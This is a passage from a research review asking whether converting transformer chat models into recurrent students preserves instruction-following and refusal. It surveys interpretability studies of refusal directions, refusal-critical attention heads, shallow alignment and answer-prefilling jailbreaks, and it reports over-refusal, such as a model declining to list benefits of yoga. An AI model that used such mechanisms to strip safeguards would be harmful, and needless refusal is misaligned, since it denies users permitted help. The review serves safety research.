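| Hauzenberger and colleagues' merged xLSTM | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.78 → 0.69 (88%) | 5.08 → 6.05 (119%) |
| The same, merged | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.74 → 0.67 (91%) | 5.20 → 5.96 (115%) |
| The same, generalist | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.78 → 0.49 (63%) | 5.08 → 5.45 (107%) |
| The same, generalist | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.74 → 0.62 (84%) | 5.20 → 5.55 (107%) |

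All six students scored lower than their teachers on IFEval. The two earlier students also scored lower on MT-Bench, but the four xLSTM students scored higher, and the merged ones did so in every question category.

The Llama generalist scored more than a third lower than its teacher on IFEval, yet GPT-5.1 graded it higher than its teacher on MT-Bench. Its answers may well have been better in some respects, but it would be less likely to comply when a user asked for a reply in two sentences, and its MT-Bench grade doesn't reflect that.

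### Why the chat results disagree

Wang and colleagues' student looks much worse in the re-test. GPT-4 gave it 7.32 and its teacher 8.00, a recovery rate of 92%, but GPT-5.1's grades put the rate at 72%. GPT-5.1 is clearly a harsher judge, since it scored the teacher 2.5 points lower than GPT-4 did. But it scored the student 3.35 points lower, so harshness alone doesn't explain the wider gap.

It is not entirely clear which student this was, because Hauzenberger and colleagues pair it with Llama-3.1 in their text but with Llama-3 in their table of scores. The table is probably right, since the student scored 56.8% on MMLU in the re-test and Wang and colleagues had reported 56.7% for the Llama-3 version. The student also seems to have been working properly. It solved 68% of the GSM8K math problems in the re-test, compared with 59% in Wang's own evaluation, though the re-test gave it worked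 examples to follow.

If the model was the same and it worked, the judge is the most likely reason for the change. GPT-5.1 may detect mistakes that GPT-4 missed. This student's recovery rate on IFEval, which doesn't use a judge, is 68%, much closer to GPT-5.1's result than to GPT-4's.

For the xLSTM students, GPT-5.1's grades conflict with the IFEval scores, and the training data are a better explanation here. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained mostly on NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets, some of which are newer than either teacher. Their loss gave more weight to matching the text than to matching the teacher, so the students were likely to drift toward the text's style. If newer models wrote the answers in those datasets and a newer judge rates their style highly, a student could beat its teacher for reasons that have little to do with conversion. GPT-5.1's grades for the teachers show how much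 such preferences can matter. It rated Llama-3.1 lower than the older Llama-3, 5.08 against 5.50, while both score 8.0 in Wang and colleagues' results.

Answer length could also contribute, because MT-Bench doesn't correct for it. A student that learned to write longer, better organized answers might score higher on MT-Bench but lower on IFEval if those habits made it exceed a word limit or break a required format.

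Training the original transformer on the same text without replacing its attention is one way to separate the effect of the data from that of conversion. Hauzenberger and colleagues mention doing this in discussing retrieval from long texts. The unconverted model also got substantially worse at retrieval, so the new layers were not the only cause of the students' losses there. The same comparison on IFEval and MT-Bench would help separate the two effects for instruction following and chat.

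Prompts and settings also matter, though probably less. QRWKV7's recovery rate on GSM8K was 71% in Goldstein and colleagues' own evaluation and 59% in the re-test. So a difference of a few points between two evaluations of the same student means little.

All of these chat tests are also short. Hauzenberger and colleagues limited MT-Bench answers to 1,024 tokens. When they hid a single fact in a text of 16,384 tokens, both teachers always retrieved it, but each merged student retrieved it only 2.4% of the time. These students might find it just as hard to recover an instruction from the start of a long conversation, and neither MT-Bench nor IFEval would detect this problem.

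### Recovery rates and win-and-tie rates

Developers often want one number that tells them whether a student can replace its teacher. An average recovery rate is a natural choice, but Hauzenberger and colleagues point out that it can hide a large loss on a few tasks. They propose counting tasks instead. If the teacher scores $A_T(b)$ on benchmark $b$, the student wins or ties, with a tolerance of $\alpha$, when

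$$A_S(b) \ge (1-\alpha)\,A_T(b).$$

The win-and-tie rate $C_\alpha$ is the share of benchmarks on which the student matches or beats its teacher, within a tolerance $\alpha$. The smallest tolerance for which $C_\alpha$ is at least one half is called $\alpha^*$, and a distillation counts as lossless if $\alpha^*$ is zero. The merged Llama student has an $\alpha^*$ of 0.02 and the merged Qwen student 0.05, which sounds very close to lossless.

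However, $\alpha^*$ is roughly one minus the median recovery rate, so it depends only on the better half of the results. The Llama student fell from 0.32 to 0.20 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 0.78 to 0.69 on IFEval, but it could have scored zero on both tests without changing $\alpha^*$.

A student could also fail a safety test completely with little effect on $\alpha^*$. Hauzenberger and colleagues list 14 benchmarks that require written answers, and their rounded scores give an $\alpha^*$ of about 0.018 for the Llama student. If they added a refusal benchmark as the fifteenth and the student failed it completely, $\alpha^*$ would rise to about 0.024. A measure like this is reasonable for comparing recipes, but it can't establish that a student has kept any particular behavior.

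### Perplexity and written answers

Many evaluations of converted models don't require the student to generate text, so they may miss a loss in chat quality. Wang and colleagues' half-attention student of Zephyr nearly matched its teacher on perplexity, but a student at about the same stage of training was still almost two points behind Zephyr on MT-Bench.

Kostelec, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Perplexity Lies*, studied this gap directly. They note that evaluations usually score a multiple-choice question $x$ by computing how probable the model finds each candidate answer $a$ and taking the most probable one:

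$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_t \ln p_S(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}).$$

Some evaluations also adjust for answer length. Alternatively, the model can write an answer, from which a program extracts the choice.

QRWKV6-7B-Instruct is an RWKV student of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, it trailed its teacher by an average of 0.2 percentage points in published results that only compared probabilities, but by 20.8 points when both models had to write their answers. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the student scored 79.0% when probabilities were compared and 49.9% when it had to write. It also did much worse than its teacher on tests that always require writing, scoring 17.4% on GSM8K against the teacher's 90.2%, and 46.6% on IFEval against 71.4%.

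One reason, which Raje and colleagues described, is that a student has to continue from its own mistakes when it generates text, but not when an evaluation only scores candidate answers. If a student made a serious mistake once every 500 tokens on average, it would finish a ten-token answer without a serious mistake 98% of the time, but a 300-token answer only 55% of the time.

Another reason, more relevant here, is answer format. Kostelec and colleagues also converted Qwen3-0.6B and tested a pure Mamba-2 student on WinoGrande, which offers two choices per question. The student scored 24.7%, while guessing would give about 50%. A score that low is hard to get unless the student often fails to give a recognizable choice. Some of what looks like lost knowledge in these results is probably a failure to answer in the requested form, which is itself a loss of instruction-following.

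*Zebra-Llama* (Yang, Rezagholizadeh et al., 2025) offers a similar explanation for its students' weaker MMLU scores. It cites earlier research in which models like Mamba had the necessary knowledge but needed more training to learn to answer with a single letter.

The Zebra-Llama models, which combine Mamba-2 layers with a compressed form of attention, also lost more on written answers than on multiple-choice tests. Yang and colleagues converted them from instruction-tuned Llama models and finished training with DPO. They compared the 8B versions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and with Llamba, a pure Mamba-2 conversion. The 8B version with the least attention kept 98% of the original model's average on eight multiple-choice tests, but 81% of its score on GSM8K. Llamba kept 97% and 74%. GSM8K requires a model to write several correct sentences in a row, though it isn't a chat test.

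Comparing probabilities can even make the worse of two recipes look better. Kostelec and colleagues trained some students to match the teacher's probabilities on a set of instruction data, and others simply to predict the same text. After 500 million tokens, with the loss covering only the answers, the students' scores were:

| Training | HellaSwag, comparing probabilities | HellaSwag, written answers | IFEval |
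|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the teacher | 45.0% | 33.9% | 47.5% |
| Predicting the text | 46.1% | 23.7% | 29.8% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would choose the second recipe and get a student that is much worse at following instructions.

The KL divergence between student and teacher, averaged over held-out text, was not a reliable guide either. Kostelec and colleagues varied how long they trained students to match the teacher on web text before moving on to instruction data. More web text always lowered the divergence. Yet between 100 million and 500 million tokens, the share of MMLU questions that students answered correctly in writing stayed at about 30%. Scores on WinoGrande and on ARC, a set of school science questions, improved somewhat.

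Most of these experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and larger students may be less fragile. But the gap was also very large for QRWKV6, which has seven billion.

### Teaching instructions after conversion

If conversion weakens instruction-following, a developer could convert first and teach the student to follow instructions afterwards. Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?*, compared this with converting a model that already follows instructions. They used SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, and built pure students with seven kinds of recurrent layer.

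The first approach was to convert the base model on 10 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tune the student, without a teacher, on SmolTalk, a dataset of 1.1 million instructions and responses. The original transformer was also fine-tuned on SmolTalk, which provides the kind of comparison missing from the MT-Bench results above. The transformer scored 56.7% on IFEval. The best student, with xLSTM layers, scored 45.1%, and the worst, with simple linear attention, scored 24.5%.

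All of these models had the same instruction data, so the data can't explain the difference. Either the recurrent layers or the damage from conversion made the students worse at learning to follow instructions. Haller and colleagues think the layers are the more likely cause. Designs that could control what they kept in their state and what they discarded generally did better, and fine-tuning widened the gaps between strong and weak designs.

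The second approach started from SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, which scored 60.2%. Students first learned to match its internal outputs on one billion tokens, then learned from its probabilities on SmolTalk. A student with DeltaNet layers scored 42.2%, up from 36.2% with the first approach. The xLSTM student fell from 45.1% to 41.7%, and three other designs lost about two points each. Haller and colleagues conclude that distilling from an instruction-tuned teacher has no consistent advantage.

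This conclusion may understate how much students inherit from their teachers. Students in the second group trained on about two billion tokens in total, compared with about 11 billion for the first group, but reached similar IFEval scores. This suggests that the teacher's post-training helped. The second group's shorter training did lead to clearly lower scores on general knowledge and, for most designs, on retrieval from long texts.

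Kostelec and colleagues' comparison is cleaner on this point because both sets of students trained on the same amount of the same instruction data. Matching the teacher's probabilities produced much better instruction-following than predicting the text. With 750 million tokens of instruction data, the best student scored 49.0% on IFEval, or 86% of its teacher's 57.1%, while the student that only predicted the text scored 31.2%. So a student can inherit a good deal of its teacher's instruction-following if it trains to match the teacher on suitable text.

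The source of those answers also made a large difference. Kostelec and colleagues tried six instruction datasets with the same student and the same number of tokens. The student's average score over six benchmarks with written answers ranged from 26.2% to 46.9%, depending on the dataset. The best dataset contained answers from Qwen3 models, the same family as the teacher. OpenHermes 2.5, which Wang and colleagues had used for fine-tuning, gave 35.2%.

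Keeping some attention layers also helped. With otherwise identical training, a hybrid student that kept seven of its 28 attention layers and used Kimi Delta Attention (a relative of Gated DeltaNet) in the rest scored 46.7% on IFEval, while a pure student with Kimi Delta Attention in all 28 scored 34.7%. With Mamba-2 instead, the hybrid scored 43.7% and the pure student 28.2%. The hybrids kept roughly 77% to 82% of the teacher's score, and the pure students 49% to 61%.

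In another experiment, freezing the remaining attention layers while the student trained on instruction data raised the average score on written answers by 5.2 percentage points, but by only 0.4 points when the evaluation compared probabilities. Kostelec and colleagues think that without freezing, instruction training overwrites abilities these layers acquired in pretraining. All three recipes compared earlier eventually train all the weights, including those in the remaining attention layers.

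## Where does refusal sit in a transformer, and does conversion replace that part?

Interpretability research suggests that refusal depends on both the attention layers, which conversion replaces, and the MLPs, which it keeps. The attention layers carry much of the information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the MLPs are mostly responsible for turning that information into a refusal. A converted model could therefore comply with a harmful request even with its MLPs intact, because its new recurrent layers give them the wrong input. The studies all used unconverted models, so what they imply for converted models is untested.

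### A direction in the residual stream

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every attention layer and every MLP adds its output to this vector, and the model computes the next token's probabilities from the total. With $e$ for the token's embedding and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for the outputs of the attention and the MLP in layer $\ell$, the final vector is

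$$x = e + \sum_\ell (a_\ell + m_\ell).$$

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal by subtracting the residual stream vector's average over 128 harmless instructions from its average over 128 harmful ones, $r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$. This one direction largely controlled refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding $r$ to the residual stream made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

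Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its refusal directions from several separate features of the model's activations. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, treat the difference in averages as the main axis of a space with several dimensions. Strengthening that axis made models refuse more, but it was less effective on role-play prompts. A converted student might likewise keep its plain refusals but lose those that depend on the weaker dimensions.

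Because the stream is a sum, its component along the refusal direction is a sum too. With $\hat r$ for the direction scaled to length one,

$$\hat r^\top x = \hat r^\top e + \sum_\ell \hat r^\top a_\ell + \sum_\ell \hat r^\top m_\ell.$$

Conversion changes $a_\ell$ in every layer it replaces. It keeps the MLPs, at least at first, but their outputs $m_\ell$ also change if their inputs do. The refusal direction will probably survive, since the student inherits embeddings, MLPs and an output layer that all use the teacher's coordinates. It is less certain that a harmful request will still move the residual stream far enough along that direction to trigger a refusal.

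Hidden-state matching only weakly protects refusal. Suppose an attention layer's output has length 1 and, on harmful requests, a component of 0.1 along the refusal direction. A recurrent layer that reproduced everything except this component would have a squared error of only 0.1², or 0.01. Training could remove this error, but only if the training text contained harmful requests or other requests that produce the same component.

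### A few attention heads

Each attention layer consists of several heads, which compute their own queries, keys and values. Llama-3-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, measured how much each head contributes to refusal. They took the head's output $O_h$ at the last token of a harmful prompt and calculated how far it points along Arditi's direction:

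$$s_h = \frac{|O_h^\top r|}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

To check that the high-scoring heads mattered, they switched them off and had a classifier judge the answers to 50 harmful prompts. Disabling only a modest number of heads made harmful answers much more common. With 50 heads off, less than 5% of the total, Llama-3 gave a detailed answer to a request it had refused before. In Llama-2, many of the same heads scored highest on every prompt, and most were in the middle and upper layers.

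If refusal depends on so few heads, conversion seriously threatens it. A pure student loses all of them. A hybrid that keeps a quarter of its attention layers would keep about 12 of the 50 heads if they were spread evenly, but because they cluster, it could keep most of them or almost none. Current recipes choose these layers without testing refusals, so how many of the heads survive is largely a matter of chance. The evidence on which layers to keep also conflicts, because an earlier study that Huang et al. cite found the important heads mainly in early layers.

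However, replacing a head is less disruptive than switching it off, because the new recurrent layer is trained to reproduce the combined output of all the heads in its layer. A head's contribution can therefore survive its removal, at least on text like the training data. Student models with a short attention window, such as Hauzenberger's, may also keep much of what the heads did on short requests.

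A damaged model can also look safe. As Huang and colleagues disabled more heads in Qwen-7B-Chat, it began more of its answers with "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by". None began this way with 50 heads disabled, compared with 4% at 100 heads and 46% at 200. The researchers interpreted this as confusion rather than restored safety. A test that searched for "I'm sorry" would count these answers as refusals, and it could make the same mistake with a badly converted student.

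The same team also made refusal less dependent on particular heads. They fine-tuned models on refusals to 256 harmful instructions while randomly disabling half the heads, and on ordinary instructions with all the heads working. This reduced the share of harmful answers under four kinds of automated jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals) from between 38% and 100% to between 0% and 21%. Over-refusal hardly changed, with Llama-3 declining 60% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 63% before. A teacher trained this way might convert more safely, because no small group of heads would be essential to refusal, but no one appears to have tried it.

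### What the MLPs contribute

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. They replaced some of the weights in a model without safety training with those from a safety-trained version. Both versions had the same architecture, so any new refusals had to come from the transplanted weights.

The larger test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. Transplanting all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, while transplanting all the attention weights produced eight. In smaller tests with two pairs of models, the MLP weights always transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. They also transferred over-refusal. The model with the transplanted MLP weights declined 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while the one with the transplanted attention weights declined two.

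This is good news for conversion, because the student starts with the teacher's MLPs. But transferring the MLP weights alone did not reproduce 39 of the safety-trained model's refusals. Those refusals must have depended on the trained attention weights or another part of the model, perhaps in combination with the MLPs. On one test of the second model pair, transferring the MLP weights reproduced only four of 30 refusals.

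The experiment also gives the MLPs easier conditions than conversion would. The recipient model had working softmax attention, which it had used since pretraining, while a converted student has recurrent layers that only approximate it. The effects of transplanting different blocks also aren't simply additive. In the larger test, transplanting six of the seven blocks of MLP layers gave 64 refusals, three more than transplanting all seven. It is hard to predict from such results how the teacher's MLPs will behave next to layers they were never trained with, especially as the main recipes eventually change the MLPs too.

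### From recognizing harm to refusing

Huang and Zong measured different things, so their results do not conflict. A model can depend on a part that safety training hardly changed. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) distinguished how much a model depends on a part from how much safety training changed it, using 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

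The first experiment used probes, simple linear classifiers trained to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the output of one layer. Probes on attention outputs did better on average than probes on MLP outputs in all 36 models, and the difference was largest in early layers. They did no better after post-training than before it, so the base models already contained the information that a request is harmful.

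They then measured how much each layer pushes the model toward refusing. For any state of the residual stream, they calculated the scores $z$ that the model would give each possible next token if it stopped there, and compared words that open a refusal with words that open a compliant answer:

$$\text{RES} = \ln\!\!\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{refusal}}\!\! e^{z_y} \;-\; \ln\!\!\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{compliance}}\!\! e^{z_y}.$$

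This equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' probabilities. A layer's contribution is the amount this value rises when the layer adds its output. Post-training increased the MLPs' contribution on harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, in all 18 pairs. It also shifted the contribution toward the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution in the median base model and 64% in the median instruction-tuned one.

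Weng and colleagues tested whether the two steps are connected by running a model on a harmless prompt with some attention outputs swapped in from a matching harmful one. Qwen3-8B refused 11 of 100 harmless prompts normally and 39 with the swapped outputs. When they also restored the original outputs of certain later MLPs, the number fell to 14. For Gemma4-12B the numbers were 14, 58 and 16. The swapped attention outputs evidently caused most of the extra refusals by changing the outputs of those MLPs.

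This suggests that a conversion could fail if the recurrent layers don't pass on the information that a request is harmful. Late MLPs would then process it like any other request, even though their weights are unchanged. Errors in the recurrent layers could also cause the model to refuse harmless requests.

The best argument that conversion on web text might preserve refusals is that base models learn to separate harmful from harmless text during pretraining, without any refusals to imitate. A recurrent layer trained on ordinary web pages might relearn the same distinction, and the inherited MLPs could then respond to it as before. If so, the conversion data wouldn't need to contain refusals, only enough text about harmful subjects.

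Reasoning models pose a harder problem. In six Qwen models, the MLPs contributed little to refusal during reasoning, but their contribution jumped at the start of the answer. By then the request may be thousands of tokens back. An attention layer can still access it directly, but a pure student has only what its state has kept. The state may not need to keep much, since the fact that a request is harmful takes less room than its exact wording, and the reasoning may also mention the danger. Still, if this account is correct, a converted model's refusals should weaken as its reasoning gets longer, and no one has tested that.

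In the swapping experiments, restoring later MLPs removed 64% to 87% of the swap's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B, wherever there was a clear effect to remove, but only 11% to 19% in Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid, so refusal may take a different path through the network when most layers are recurrent. One model isn't enough to establish this, though, and the swap's effect on actual answers was also weak in the other models when they reasoned first.

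### The first few tokens of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied at what point in an answer a model refuses, rather than where in the network. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When Qi et al. made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A model that has started to refuse tends to keep refusing, with or without safety training.

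Qi and colleagues also compared the safety-trained and base models token by token on harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. They call this shallow alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the start of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. If an opening is long enough, a base model already continues it consistently, so fine-tuning and DPO make only small changes at later positions.

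A refusal that depends on the first five tokens happens before the drift that Raje and colleagues observed can build up, so it could survive in a converted model that is much worse at long calculations.

But a student that gets those opening tokens wrong is unlikely to recover, and distillation gives them no special weight. One of the Llama-2 refusals that Qi et al. quote is 325 tokens long, so its first five tokens make up 1.5% of the answer. A student could match the other 320 very closely and still have learned the first five badly.

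How much a conversion error matters depends on the teacher's margin. If the only possible openings are a refusal and a compliant one, the probability of refusing is $1/(1+e^{-\text{RES}})$. If conversion lowers RES by 4, a request that scored 10 in the teacher would still be refused 99.8% of the time, but the refusal probability for a request that scored 4 would fall from 98% to 50%.

Weng's figures suggest that refusal of clearly harmful requests has some margin for error. In the six Qwen models, with reasoning off, the layers together raised the score by roughly 12 more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. A moderately damaged student would probably still decline the obvious cases and make most of its mistakes on borderline requests. It could then do well on a test of blatantly harmful prompts even though it had lost much of its teacher's judgment.

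The tokens just before the answer also matter. Chat models receive each conversation in a template whose markers show where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction at these markers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the model's internal signal of harm is much easier to read there than in the tokens the model generates, even when the markers are inserted partway through an answer.

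Web pages rarely contain such markers, so when Goldstein and colleagues convert a model on web text alone, its recurrent layers get almost no training at the positions where the signal seems strongest. The chat data in Wang's and Hauzenberger's recipes do contain them. If the markers are as important as these studies suggest, a student converted on harmless chat data should refuse more reliably than one converted on web text, even if neither dataset contains a refusal. This prediction is also untested. The effect may be small, since Goldstein's student kept most of its teacher's ability to follow instructions and must have handled the markers to do so.

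Training can make alignment deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of the training examples and measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer becomes than in an unaligned model. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the average difference in log probability rose from 3.3 to 9.0. If the logarithms are natural, that is a change from about 27 times less likely to about 8,000 times less likely. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before answering, and the effect of safety training then spreads over the whole assessment.

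Students of such teachers might handle a bad opening better. But they would also have more to learn from the teacher, and a long assessment gives a recurrent model more time to drift. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

### Refusal inside recurrent models

Early attempts to find refusal in recurrent models had mixed results. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied three techniques developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV models, and most of them worked. For example, probes could recover correct answers from a Mamba model that had been trained to give wrong ones. Adding a direction to the residual stream also changed several behaviors, but it had very little effect on refusal in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, and less effect in a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model than in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

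This may be due more to the models' training than to their architecture. Paulo et al. had fine-tuned the two recurrent models only on the instruction dataset OpenHermes 2.5, so they may have had few refusals to strengthen. A three-billion-parameter transformer with the same fine-tuning hardly responded either.

Bosco and Srinivasan later used recurrent models that had been trained to refuse. They trained a probe for harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B and transferred it to other models by rotating one model's activations to line up with the other's, which can't create a distinction that isn't already there. The transferred probe separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2. On the hardest category of prompts, it scored 0.75 in Falcon-Mamba, slightly below the 0.78 for a probe trained on that model itself (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

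They also strengthened each model's own refusal direction whenever a probe detected a harmful prompt. This made jailbreaks that tell the model how to begin its answer less successful in all four kinds of architecture:

| Model | Architecture | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Transformer | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Recurrent | 98.0% | 5.0% |
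| RWKV-6 | Recurrent | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2, at its attention layers | Hybrid | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Zamba2, at its Mamba layers | Hybrid | 31.7% | 5.0% |

Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that, as a defense, this is no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe fires. But it shows that refusal doesn't require softmax attention, or even separate MLPs, which Falcon-Mamba lacks. These models learned to refuse with the architecture they already had, though, while a converted student has to inherit its refusals from a model with a different architecture.

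The refusal direction worked best when calculated from a layer's output before the model added it to the residual stream. This is encouraging because hidden-state matching trains the recurrent layer to reproduce the attention layer's output at that same point. Conversion also keeps the MLPs, whose output gave a usable direction in both transformers.

A probe can't show that a model still refuses. Codestral-Mamba, a recurrent model for writing code, rarely declines harmful requests. Yet a probe on its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 1.00, and strengthening the refusal direction never produced a refusal in coherent text. A converted student could likewise still encode that a request is harmful but have no tendency to refuse it.

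It may be harder to explain why a particular student fails than to detect the failure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that many techniques don't apply directly to recurrent models and lists tracing causes through state updates as an open problem. Weng's swapping experiment, for example, changes a layer's output at one position. In a recurrent layer, the information behind that output has passed through every earlier state update, so it is much harder to trace back to particular words in the request.

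Refusal directions should be easier to study in converted models than in other recurrent models. Directions from unrelated models usually don't line up, which is why Bosco and Srinivasan needed a rotation to align them. A converted model shares its teacher's coordinates, so the teacher's refusal direction should work in it unchanged. Bosco and Srinivasan tested no converted models, so this prediction is also untested, but checking it would take only a few hundred prompts and access to both models' activations.

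## Has anyone measured refusal or safety in converted models?

No published study appears to have compared how often a teacher and its converted student refuse the same harmful requests, how often they wrongly refuse harmless ones, or how well they resist jailbreaks. The closest thing to direct evidence is a warning from Chen and colleagues that their conversion may weaken alignment, but they based it on their choice of training text and did not measure the effect. They also say that recovering the original model's capabilities efficiently is still an open problem.

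Other evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues ran a truthfulness benchmark on their converted models, and a few researchers have studied refusal in recurrent models that were never transformers.

### What the conversion papers tested

Wang's, Goldstein's and Hauzenberger's teams report results for their own students and for several made by other teams. Those other students include Llamba, the pure Mamba-2 conversion; ARWKV, a conversion of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose developers started from Goldstein's early code; and LoLCATs, a family of students that use a simple form of linear attention. The table shows which behaviors the three papers cover between them.

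| Converted model | Knowledge | Chat | Instructions | Truthfulness | Refusal | Over-refusal | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba hybrids (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| QRWKV (Goldstein and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| xLSTM students (Hauzenberger and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Llamba | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
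| ARWKV | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| LoLCATs | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Goldstein and colleagues tested only knowledge, math, code and the use of long texts. The chat and instruction results for QRWKV and the IFEval results for Wang's hybrid come from Hauzenberger's re-test. The separate papers on Llamba, ARWKV and LoLCATs may report more than the Goldstein, Hauzenberger and Wang papers do.

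Hauzenberger and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests. Of their 14 benchmarks with written answers, ten cover math or code, two cover science, one covers instruction following, and one covers chat. They conclude that their converted models are "prime candidates for a drop-in replacement" where efficiency matters, but none of the 14 benchmarks tests whether a converted model declines the same requests as the original.

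Raje and colleagues likewise describe their method as preserving the teacher's "learned representations and behavior". In the results they highlight, their students recovered 87–94% of their teachers' performance on commonsense reasoning, 100% on retrieval and 83–93% on mathematics. A student could recover all of these abilities and still not decline the same requests as its teacher.

Good multiple-choice scores can't stand in for the missing tests, as two more of Goldstein and colleagues' results illustrate. They measure a student's relative score as

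$$\frac{s-r}{t-r},$$

where $s$ is the student's accuracy, $t$ the teacher's and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing. Llamba's relative score averages 98.7% on five multiple-choice tests. On HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs, it solved 6.1% of the problems and its teacher solved 56.1%. Goldstein's own QRWKV7 averages 101.3% on the same five tests, slightly better than its teacher. On RULER, a set of tasks that require using a long text, it scored 16.5% at 16,384 tokens and its teacher scored 69.7%.

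Only a test of refusals would show whether they held up better or worse than programming did in Llamba. They might have held up much better, since declining a request takes less skill than writing a program.

### Truthfulness scores

TruthfulQA is the published benchmark that comes closest to measuring safety. It asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Wang and colleagues included it among ten tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. Each student model below started from the weights of the original model in the first column and kept half of its attention layers. Scores are percentages.

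| Original model | Original | Mamba student | Mamba student after DPO | Mamba-2 student | Mamba-2 student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.67 | 40.02 | 46.07 | 40.31 | 50.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.01 | 42.02 | 48.53 | 34.78 | 50.28 |

Before DPO, the two 8B students score two to three points below the original on TruthfulQA. The benchmark has 817 questions, so a score near 43% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and a drop this size could be chance. One 3B student scores above its original and the other below. After DPO, all four students score higher than the originals, by up to 12 points.

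The TruthfulQA results may show that conversion did little damage to truthfulness and that preference training more than repaired it, but they provide very little evidence about refusal. The benchmark's questions are harmless and the right response is a correct answer, so a model that would tell anyone how to blow up a house could still get a perfect score.

The scoring method weakens the connection further. The evaluation only compares the answers provided, so the student generates no text and can't decline. QRWKV6 collapsed on written answers, so even the truthfulness result might not hold when students have to generate their own.

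DPO's large effect is another reason for caution. It raised the Mamba-2 students' scores by 9.9 and 15.5 points, far more than they had lost in conversion. The final scores therefore mostly reflect the preference data, which could have made the students more truthful but also less likely to refuse.

TruthfulQA also barely distinguishes a working student from a broken one. Wang and colleagues' student with randomly initialized Mamba layers could hardly chat, but it scored 34.01%. The model that lost half its attention layers without replacements was just as broken and scored 32.39%. The 3B Mamba-2 student in the table, which had a respectable 6.5 on MT-Bench before DPO, scored 34.78%, less than a point above the randomly initialized student. These numbers come from separate experiments and the scoring may differ a little. Even so, scores this close make TruthfulQA a poor test for subtle damage.

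Wang and colleagues converted Llama-3-8B-Instruct into Mamba-2 students with different numbers of attention layers and trained them all with DPO. The student with half its attention layers scored 57.74% on truthfulness, and scores fell to 55.33%, 50.00% and 40.20% for students with a quarter, an eighth and none. If preference training has less effect on a student with less attention, repeating a teacher's safety training might restore fewer refusals in a pure Mamba-2 student than in a hybrid. But MMLU scores also fell, from 55.70% to 45.19%, so the pure student may just have been a weaker model overall.

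### Recurrent models trained from scratch

More is known about safety in recurrent models trained from scratch. Jailbreak experiments by Bosco and Srinivasan showed that Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2 can all refuse. They also found that the internal difference between harmful and harmless prompts appears early and in small models. In five base Mamba models with 130 million to seven billion parameters, a probe separated the two kinds of prompt with scores of 0.89 to 0.99.

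Recurrent layers can support refusal, so a purely recurrent student doesn't have to lose it. If a student stopped refusing, the conversion process would have caused the loss, and a better conversion method might preserve the behavior.

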